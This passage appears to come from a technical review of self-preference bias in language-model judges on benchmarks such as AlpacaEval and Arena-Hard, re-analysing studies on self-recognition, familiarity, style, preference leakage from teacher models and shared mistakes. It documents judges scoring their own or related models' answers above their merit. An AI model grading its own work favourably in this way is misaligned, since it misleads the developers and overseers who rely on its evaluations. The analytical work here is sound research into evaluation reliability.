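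One of the study's examples suggests another explanation for such disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the judges scored it below their usual level, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761 for its own captions. It may have favoured its own text, but it may well have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it judged the caption, in which case it would also have approved of another model's caption about beehives.

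### Mistakes that don't depend on the author

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this alternative by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks another model's. For a judge J, a correct opponent R and another model K that also got the question wrong,

excess = P(J picks its own wrong answer over R's) − P(J picks K's wrong answer over R's).

The researchers call this comparison the Evaluator Quality Baseline, where "baseline" means a control condition rather than a benchmark's fixed opponent. When several other models got the same question wrong, the researchers average over those models. On tasks without an answer key, they count an answer as wrong if a panel of models ranked it below R's. They applied the comparison to four earlier experiments, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and of Chen, Wang and colleagues, using 16 models, nine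 datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers.

Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summarisation. The reduction varied widely. It was only about 50% in some combinations but more than 100% in many others, because the judge picked other models' wrong answers more often than its own. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

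For Qwen2.5-Instruct judges on AlpacaEval prompts, the size of the reduction depends on the judge. The opponent is always Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as in the experiment on size by Chen, Wang and colleagues, and the third column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| Parameters of the judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
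| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was guessing. It picked the worse answer half the time, regardless of which model had written it. Guessing alone can produce a very high DBG score. If a model's answers should win 8% of contests but it picks at random, it gives itself 50% and gets a DBG score of 42 points, almost exactly what Chen, Wang and colleagues measured for this model. Their conclusion that larger judges are less biased therefore mostly reflects differences in competence. Larger judges make fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes depends on who wrote the answer. The largest judge in the table picked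 its own worse answers more than twice as often as other models' worse answers.

This trend could also arise because the comparison requires both answers to be worse than the opponent's but doesn't require them to be equally bad. A strong judge's losing answers may be only slightly worse than the opponent's, while the other models' answers lose by more. The judge would then have a good reason to prefer its own. The researchers tried two stricter comparisons, one using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's and the other using only answers from models with similar overall accuracy. Both gave results that were less precise but consistent with the main method's, so narrow losses probably don't account for the whole excess.

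Whether an excess remained also depended on the task:

| Task | Judges with a significant excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 5 of 8 | 22.9 points (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Translation | 3 of 3 | 8.1 points (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Truthfulness | 3 of 3 | 12.3 points (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 7 of 11 | 23.3 points (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 7 of 11 | 10.3 points (Qwen2.5-72B) |
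| Mathematics (MATH500) | 2 of 11 | 20.0 points (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| News summaries | 0 of 2 | None above zero |

Self-preference bias nearly vanished in mathematics, where the verdict depends on whether the judge can follow the solution. More of the bias remained on open-ended tasks, which make up most of AlpacaEval. It also remained on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the researchers suggest that judges may be responding to a persuasive style of explanation they learned in training.

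On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points less often than they picked other models' worse summaries. Both appear biased against their own text, though the choice of comparison models may explain the result for GPT-4. Those models were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer than GPT-4, so their worse summaries may have been better than GPT-4's worse summaries.

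### Pairs of equally good answers

If two answers are equally good, an unbiased judge that must pick one should choose its own half the time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference with such pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale.

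Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (share of pairs of other models' answers in which it picks a designated answer in both orders).

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had a bias of 0.307 and chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.229 and did so in only 19%.

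Some of these models were too unreliable as judges for the result to mean much. Yang and colleagues also tested each judge's competence on 100 pairs with a large difference in quality, at least 2.5 points. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

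Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its accuracy on the easy pairs predicted its bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge, at 87%, and also the most biased. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 were about equally accurate but had biases of 0.024 and 0.226.

The subtraction removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. They describe the second term as a control for general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But they define it over all ordered pairs, so every pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, the pair adds one success in two. The term therefore equals half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, regardless of which answers the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself if it writes long answers, and to favour others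 if it writes short ones. The second case may explain negative scores like Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The paired answers are also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time, so their average can't place an answer that precisely. Three human experts who grouped similar answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs. That is a good result, since the researchers deliberately selected difficult cases, but some pairs could still have real differences in quality. The study's breakdown by type of task is less usable because it gives two conflicting sets of figures. For the same model on text generation, the bias is 0.86 in one set and 0.336 in the other.

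### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

AlpacaEval 2.0's judge answers with a single token, while Arena-Hard's writes out its reasoning first. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning first lowered harmful self-preference propensity on MATH500 from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B. Models trained to reason at length did better still in most cases. Reasoning first helped less on knowledge questions, where it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's propensity from 48% to 41%.

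*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the experiment and got mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that Qwen2.5-14B picked its own wrong answer on MATH500 60% of the time without reasoning and 27% with it. In the repetition, the rate rose with reasoning, from 36% to 46%. The difference between this rate and the rate for other models' wrong answers also rose, from −2.8 to 18.4 percentage points. The size of the change is uncertain because the version without reasoning had only 28 cases, but Qwen models generally showed more self-preference when they reasoned.

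Two more results count against reasoning as a general remedy. Chen, Wang and colleagues found DBG scores of 4.8 and 0.6 points for two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation sometimes raised the bias slightly. A more structured prompt worked better, in which the judge picked the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided. This reduced the bias of all four models they tried, by 31.5% on average.

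### What shared mistakes do to a win rate

A judge that never favours its own text can still put challengers at a disadvantage when it is also the baseline. The baseline's mistakes fall on the prompts that are hardest for the judge, because they are the same model. A challenger that answers one of these prompts correctly should win, but the judge may not recognise the correct answer. When a challenger makes a mistake on a prompt the judge can solve, the challenger usually loses.

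As an illustration, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly. On those, it recognises a wrong answer from a challenger 95% of the time. On the 20 that it gets wrong, it guesses. It has no preference for its own text, and when two answers are both right or both wrong, each gets half a win. Three challengers would then score as follows:

| Challenger | Correct on the judge's 20 failures | Correct on the judge's 80 successes | True win rate | Measured win rate |
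|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 65 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| B | 0 | 80 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| C | 18 | 65 | 51.5% | 43.3% |

Challenger A is as accurate as the judge but appears to lose to it. The loss is 0.27 in log-odds, and a bonus of that size for the judge's own text would produce the same score on a single leaderboard. Challenger B makes the same mistakes as the judge and shows no loss. Challenger C answers three more prompts correctly than A but gets the same score, because a guess counts as half a win on average, and so does a tie between two wrong answers. C therefore ranks below B even though it is the most accurate of the three. Shared mistakes can distort the level of the scores, the comparison with the judge, and the order of the challengers.

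A different baseline would remove this disadvantage under some conditions. Suppose an unrelated model, like A, were correct on 15 of the judge's failures and 65 of its successes. The judge's guesses would then hurt both models equally, and A would score 50%. Although the judge would be no more competent, its mistakes would no longer line up with those of only one model.

The matched comparisons in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* give an idea of how large the two effects are for real judges. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own incorrect answer to an MMLU question with an opponent's correct one, it picked its own 62.0% of the time. It picked other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time. A challenger with the correct answer would therefore lose 42.7 points of the credit it deserved because the judge couldn't recognise the right answer, and another 19.3 points because the wrong answer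 was the judge's own. For Llama-3.1-8B, these losses were 35.2 and 0.3 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the judge's failure to recognise the right answer.

On AlpacaEval prompts, authorship explains a larger share of capable judges' mistakes in their own favour. Qwen2.5-32B picked its own worse answers 22.3% of the time. Of those 22.3 points, 10.4 would have occurred with another author, so authorship accounted for the other 11.9, or slightly more than half. The average share across all judges and tasks was about a tenth. Benchmark developers choose strong models as judges, so the higher share is probably more relevant to a leaderboard of this kind.

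Shared mistakes can also affect judges on questions they can answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. In a test of 20 such gradings, it failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when it reasoned first, and 3 times when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand. This last method would be less useful when the judge is also the baseline, because on prompts where the baseline's answer is wrong, the judge's own solution would often contain the same mistake.

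None of these experiments measured self-preference in GPT-4 Turbo, the judge and baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the results for related models disagree. GPT-4 gave itself a higher win rate than people gave it on Zheng and colleagues' questions, but it preferred other models' summaries to its own in the matched comparison. GPT-4o had a small positive bias in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, but it had one of the two lowest self-preference scores among Koyama and colleagues' 12 caption judges when the judges had human captions for comparison. Because the bias varied so much between versions of other models, these results can't be used to correct AlpacaEval's scores.

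## Experiments on the causes: recognition, familiarity, style and shared training

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't tell the judge which model wrote an answer, so a judge that favours its own text must be responding to something in the text. Researchers have proposed that judges recognise their own writing, or that they favour any text that is predictable to them, a particular style, or answers from models with similar training.

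As calculated earlier, using a different baseline would remove a bonus that the judge gives only to its own text, but not an advantage that some challengers gain by resembling the judge. The proposed causes differ in which of these effects they would produce.

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which was better. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to its own summary.

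GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones, but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

To test whether recognition causes self-preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using up to 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing. With all 500 training articles, both models exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

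Better summaries don't seem to explain this. When evaluators compared summaries from the fine-tuned and original models, they gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46, slightly below an even split.

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. The resulting models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuning procedure didn't create the correlation. But it also means that something other than recognition training can move both measures together.

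Fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident, which may explain the result because both measures are averages of confidence. A model that already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions would score higher on both just by becoming more confident. The two prompts are also very similar, since each shows two summaries and asks for "1" or "2". A model trained intensively on the authorship question may carry its answers over to the quality question, which an ordinary judge has no reason to do.

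The correlation between individual answers is also hard to interpret. On one news collection, Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary correlated strongly with its confidence that the summary was better (Kendall's tau of 0.73) before fine-tuning. Since Llama 2 could barely recognise its own summaries, it was probably giving much the same answer to both questions. After fine-tuning on 500 articles from that collection, the correlation fell to 0.58, while GPT-3.5's rose from 0.41 to 0.74.

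Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence for a causal link. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so they could not tell whether any one model's preference was justified or biased.

If recognition is the cause, the size of the baseline's bonus depends on how easily the judge can tell the baseline's answer from the challenger's. That may not depend on whether the challenger is from the same model family. GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

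If the baseline came from an unrelated model, the bonus would disappear unless the judge mistook a challenger's answers for its own. GPT-4 seems unlikely to do this often, because when it was shown one summary at a time, it almost never identified one as its own, even when it had written it.

### Labels that name the author

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can change its verdict. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author's name, then swapped the labels. On one of the news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

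*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* isolates the effect of authorship labels by removing differences in writing. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a prewritten list of 200, then rated the selections from 1 to 7. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally without labels. They then presented every selection both as the judge's own and as another language model's.

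The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. The real author changed it by only 0.02 points. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "other" label.

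A follow-up with 90 research proposals gave a more mixed result. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

Benchmark answers carry no such labels, so this effect can't raise a baseline's score unless an answer names its developer. The experiment shows how judges behave when told that a piece of work is their own, but not whether they reach that conclusion from unlabelled text.

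The researchers also see their results as evidence against familiarity as a cause. Each model had recognisable habits in choosing story elements, yet judges didn't favour their own selections without labels. This is a weak test of familiarity with text, because all the selections consisted of the same prewritten sentences in random order.

### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

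log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of each token),

and perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour low-perplexity text in general. They had models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the verdicts with the site visitors' votes. For six open models, they also calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by that difference.

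Four of the six models (Koala, OASST-Pythia and two versions of Vicuna) favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than human voters did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about equally often whether they or another model had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that familiarity, rather than authorship, leads judges to favour their own text.

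This explanation has gaps. OASST-Pythia favoured familiar text and found its own answers more familiar than others', but relative to other models' answers, it rated its own slightly lower than the voters did. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference bias of the eight judges in the study, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. They later found the same preference for familiar text in newer Llama models, though only for answers by other models. The comparison also didn't control for length or style, so judges may have been responding to something else that predictable answers have in common.

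*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares familiarity with recognition as causes of self-preference in judges that check answers against a list of criteria. It measures self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, which are the most familiar to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the bias on health questions, but not on programming problems. However, this controls for familiarity only roughly, since the judges' own outputs may be the most familiar even within that quarter.

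The same study asked judges whether they had written each output. Self-preference was stronger for outputs the judges recognised as their own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the programming problems. This doesn't show that recognition caused the preference, because a judge may be more likely to say it wrote an answer that it considers good.

If familiarity is the cause, a new baseline won't correct the order of the challengers. Consider again the earlier example in which challenger A has a true win rate of 50% and writes like the judge, while challenger B has a true win rate of 55% and writes differently. Suppose the judge's log-odds fall by 0.5 for each extra unit of log-perplexity:

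| Text | Log-perplexity for the judge | Win rate against the judge's own text | Win rate against an equally strong, unrelated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own | 1.0 | 50.0% | Not used |
| Challenger A | 1.2 | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Challenger B | 1.8 | 45.0% | 55.0% |

The unrelated baseline in this example has a log-perplexity of 1.8. Both win rates rise, but A stays ahead of B because A's text is still more familiar to the judge. Only a different judge or a correction for perplexity would restore the right order.

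### Style

Chen, Wang and colleagues measure self-preference as the difference between a judge's verdicts and those of a panel. To test the effect of style, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this experiment.

The scores fell in the comparisons highlighted in the paper. With the attractive style, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The changes for the two large models are too small to distinguish from noise.

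Once DeepSeek-V3 has rewritten both answers, the judge may no longer recognise its own, and its own may no longer be the more familiar one, so the experiment can't separate style from recognition or familiarity. It does suggest that wording matters as well as content, because Chen and colleagues used a text-embedding model to compare the rewritten answers with the originals and found that their meanings were similar.

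Rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. If Llama-3.1-8B was guessing, it would give its own answers a win rate of 50% both before and after rewriting. If the panel gave the original answers 31% and the rewritten ones 43%, Llama's score would fall from 19 points to 7 even though the judge had not changed.

In another experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The starting scores appear to be those of the base models. The developers' own assistant versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6 respectively. Models with the same training probably write more alike, so each judge's own answers have fewer distinctive features for it to prefer.

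On a leaderboard, a judge's preference for its own style would help challengers that write like it. Adjustments for length and formatting correct only for what they measure, so they may miss differences in tone or sentence structure.

### A taste that many models share

Judges may also share a preference for one model's writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) that included gpt-4-1106-preview, the judge and baseline in AlpacaEval 2.0. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and all five then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person.

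All five models chose GPT-4 Turbo's product descriptions over the human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time.

Żatuchin analyzed 21,828 choices to calculate how much more often a model chose its own text than the text's general popularity and the model's general preference for machine-written text would predict. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so any average self-preference among these models was probably small. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste.

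These results don't establish how GPT-4 Turbo behaves in AlpacaEval, because every choice was between a model's text and a person's. A general preference for machine-written text would not favor either answer when both come from models. But the five models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions over human-written ones between 55% and 76% of the time, and chose GPT-4 Turbo's more often still. People also chose GPT-4 Turbo's more often than GPT-3.5's, but the gap was smaller (36% to 29%).

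If language models do overvalue GPT-4 Turbo's style, using that model as the baseline would lower every challenger's score even with an unrelated judge, and comparing judges wouldn't reveal the error.

Żatuchin also re-analysed a question-answering experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) and found a much larger difference of 14.8 points in favour of a model's own text. In that experiment, each model had written a passage containing its own answer to the question. It may have chosen its own passage because of the answer, regardless of how the passage was written.

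### Training on a related model's output

Many challengers have been trained on text written by a stronger model, which may be the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour these "student" models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from base models to avoid effects from earlier training on other models' text. The three teachers then judged pairs of the students' answers to the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts.

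For two teachers i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to i's student. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A_i)/A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j)/A_j],

where A_i is the average win rate that the two judges give to i's student, and A_j is the same for j's student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself produce a positive score.

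| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. Each score combines two judges' preferences, so it can't show whether Gemini alone caused the large scores or whether GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. A difference in how sharply the judges separate good answers from bad ones could also contribute.

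The effect weakened when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues tested Mistral students that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced these teachers as judges, the average score across the two benchmarks fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%, though weaker judges may also produce lower scores because their verdicts are noisier. The preference persisted in a second generation of students, which had learned from the first students' answers and still had a score of about 20% with the original teachers as judges.

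When the teachers only chose between pairs of existing answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the average score was 5.2%. Learning from a teacher's text therefore seems to matter more than learning from its preferences. Among students that learned from a teacher's text, the score rose with the share of that text in the training data, without a clear threshold.

Recognition doesn't seem necessary for this bias. The judges were generally no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. The answers carried traces of their teachers, and the judges may have responded to them without being able to identify the source.

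Some of the traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. But paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the bias in a separate test on human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4's students.

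An unrelated baseline wouldn't remove this advantage, which could be large. Suppose two equally good students have a leakage score of 18.4%, as on AlpacaEval, and both judges are equally biased. Each judge would give its own student a win rate of 59.2%, a bonus of 0.37 in log-odds. Against a fixed baseline, that bonus would raise a challenger's win rate from 41% to 50%.

The evidence from the actual AlpacaEval leaderboard is much weaker. Li, Sun and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than in Chatbot Arena. There was no comparison group of similar models that hadn't learned from GPT-4, so such a small shift could have many causes.

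Other evidence suggests that judges prefer related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares each judge's preference for a model from its own family with the preferences of human annotators and six control judges. In most pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored that model more than either the humans or the control judges did. By contrast, Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo chose each other's texts slightly less often than expected, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about families in general.

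### Similar mistakes

A judge can also favour a challenger because the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this similarity on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

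The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement assumes that each model keeps its accuracy but spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3, or about 41%. If they actually agree 70% of the time, their similarity is 0.49.

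Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They measured how similar nine judges were to 39 other models on the multiple-choice versions, then had the judges mark those models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. This held after controlling for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

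In one case, this reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

This can happen if the judge just accepts the same wrong answers as the model, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes, even if it doesn't prefer the model's style or recognise its family.

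Goel and colleagues had judges mark answers to factual questions one at a time, so their results don't show how large the effect is in pairwise comparisons of open-ended answers. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. The strongest challengers and judges may therefore often share mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

### When the judge writes its own answer first

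Arena-Hard's prompt could introduce a preference for the baseline even if the judge otherwise has none. It includes the instruction to "begin your evaluation by generating your own answer to the prompt". The judge must then compare both models' answers with its own and correct any mistakes before giving a verdict.

An example from Li, Chiang and colleagues shows how the judge's own answer might influence its decision. The task was to write a folk tune in written notation. The judge composed a melody and described its structure, a repeated section followed by a contrasting one, as typical of folk music. It then preferred GPT-4's tune to GPT-3.5's, partly because GPT-3.5's had no contrasting section. The judge might have used the same criterion without writing a tune first, so the example only illustrates the possibility.

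If the same model had written the baseline, the judge would in effect be comparing both answers with its own second attempt at the question. The two attempts would probably share an approach, a style and some mistakes, so an equally good but different answer from a challenger would look less like the judge's own. The effect should be weaker in the original Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers against an older GPT-4, and strongest in setups like the NeMo Skills proposal, which used o3-mini as both judge and baseline.

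The instruction could also make the judge fairer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made fewer errors grading answers to mathematics problems when it worked out a solution first, and a judge that solves the problem correctly is better able to notice the baseline's mistakes. Which effect is larger may depend on how often the judge gets the answer right.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether instructing a judge to write its own answer first favours a baseline by the same model. Experiments on reasoning before a verdict don't settle this, because a judge can reason about two answers without writing a third. In a direct test, one judge would compare the same stored answers with and without the instruction, explaining its verdict both times. Repeating the test with an unrelated baseline would show whether the instruction lowers challengers' log-odds of winning more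 when the judge also wrote the baseline.

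## The same answers graded by other judges and by panels

Benchmarks store every model's answers, so researchers can have a second judge grade the same texts. Any change in the scores then comes from the judge. Replacing the judge removes the original judge's preference for its own text but introduces the new judge's preferences.

### Three judges on AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as alternative judges for a few models from AlpacaEval's leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo appears to have remained the baseline, although the caption's description of the scores as win rates "against the judge" suggests that the baseline changed too. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50.0 under all three judges, while Claude 3 Opus scores 43.3 when it is the judge, where a comparison with itself would give exactly 50. The win rates are length-controlled, and the last two columns convert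 the changes into log-odds.

| Challenger | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Mistral Large as judge | Change, GPT-4 Turbo to Opus | Change, GPT-4 Turbo to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4% | 43.3% | 47.5% | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Mistral Large | 32.7% | 28.2% | 45.5% | −0.21 | +0.54 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2% | 20.5% | 34.3% | −0.52 | +0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3% | 16.7% | 28.9% | −0.18 | +0.53 |

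Every judge ranks the challengers in the same order. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but "is often smaller than general model differences". Agreement on the ranking is an easy test, though, because there are only four challengers and most of them are far apart.

The choice of judge does matter for the one close pair, Mistral Large and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo puts Mistral Large ahead by 0.12 in log-odds, while Opus, which is related to neither model, puts it ahead by 0.42. A family bonus of 0.30 from GPT-4 Turbo to the older GPT-4 would explain the difference. But GPT-3.5, which comes from the same developer, shows no sign of a bonus, since it trails Mistral Large by about 0.7 under both judges.

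All four challengers score higher when Mistral Large replaces GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 0.39 on average, but three of the four score lower when Opus does. An independent judge can therefore give challengers lower scores than the model that wrote the baseline, so GPT-4 Turbo's preference for its own text can't be the only difference between the judges. Whether GPT-4 Turbo's own scores are too low or mostly too high depends on which replacement the reader trusts.

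Opus is the only challenger that gains when Opus is the judge. Its log-odds rise by 0.12 while those of the other three fall by 0.30 on average, a relative gain of 0.42. Mistral Large's relative gain when it is the judge is 0.21.

These gains also reflect how sharply each judge separates the models. The log-odds of the best and worst challengers differ by 1.04 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 1.34 with Opus and 0.80 with Mistral Large. All four challengers are weaker than the baseline, so a sharper judge lowers all their scores. For the three challengers other than Opus, log-odds under Opus are about 1.3 times those under GPT-4 Turbo. Scaling Opus's own log-odds by the same factor would take them from −0.39 to −0.51. They went to −0.27, so the unexplained gain is 0.24 instead of 0.42. The same adjustment raises Mistral Large's gain from 0.21 to 0.27.

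Even the adjusted figures are based on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo gives its own text no bonus. If its bonus were 0.2, the bonus for Opus would be only 0.04, given the same scores. Three judges and four challengers aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

The scores are more useful for checking whether Opus really lost to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo gave Opus 40.4%, which may reflect self-preference, but Opus also preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, even though any self-preference would have raised its own score. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, gave Opus 47.5%, close enough to 50% that 805 prompts may be too few to show a real difference. Opus probably did lose by these judges' standards, though all three may overvalue GPT-4 Turbo's style, as Żatuchin's re-analysis suggests language models might.

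### Four judges and an ensemble on Arena-Hard

In a larger test on Arena-Hard-Auto, Li, Chiang and colleagues compared the rankings from four judges with Chatbot Arena's, keeping GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. They also combined the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro into an ensemble.

Besides Spearman's rho, they report two measures based on confidence intervals. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement is the average score over all model pairs. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and agree on their order, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the order, and 0 if either doesn't separate them.

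| Judge | Relation to the baseline | Spearman's rho | Confidence agreement | Separability |
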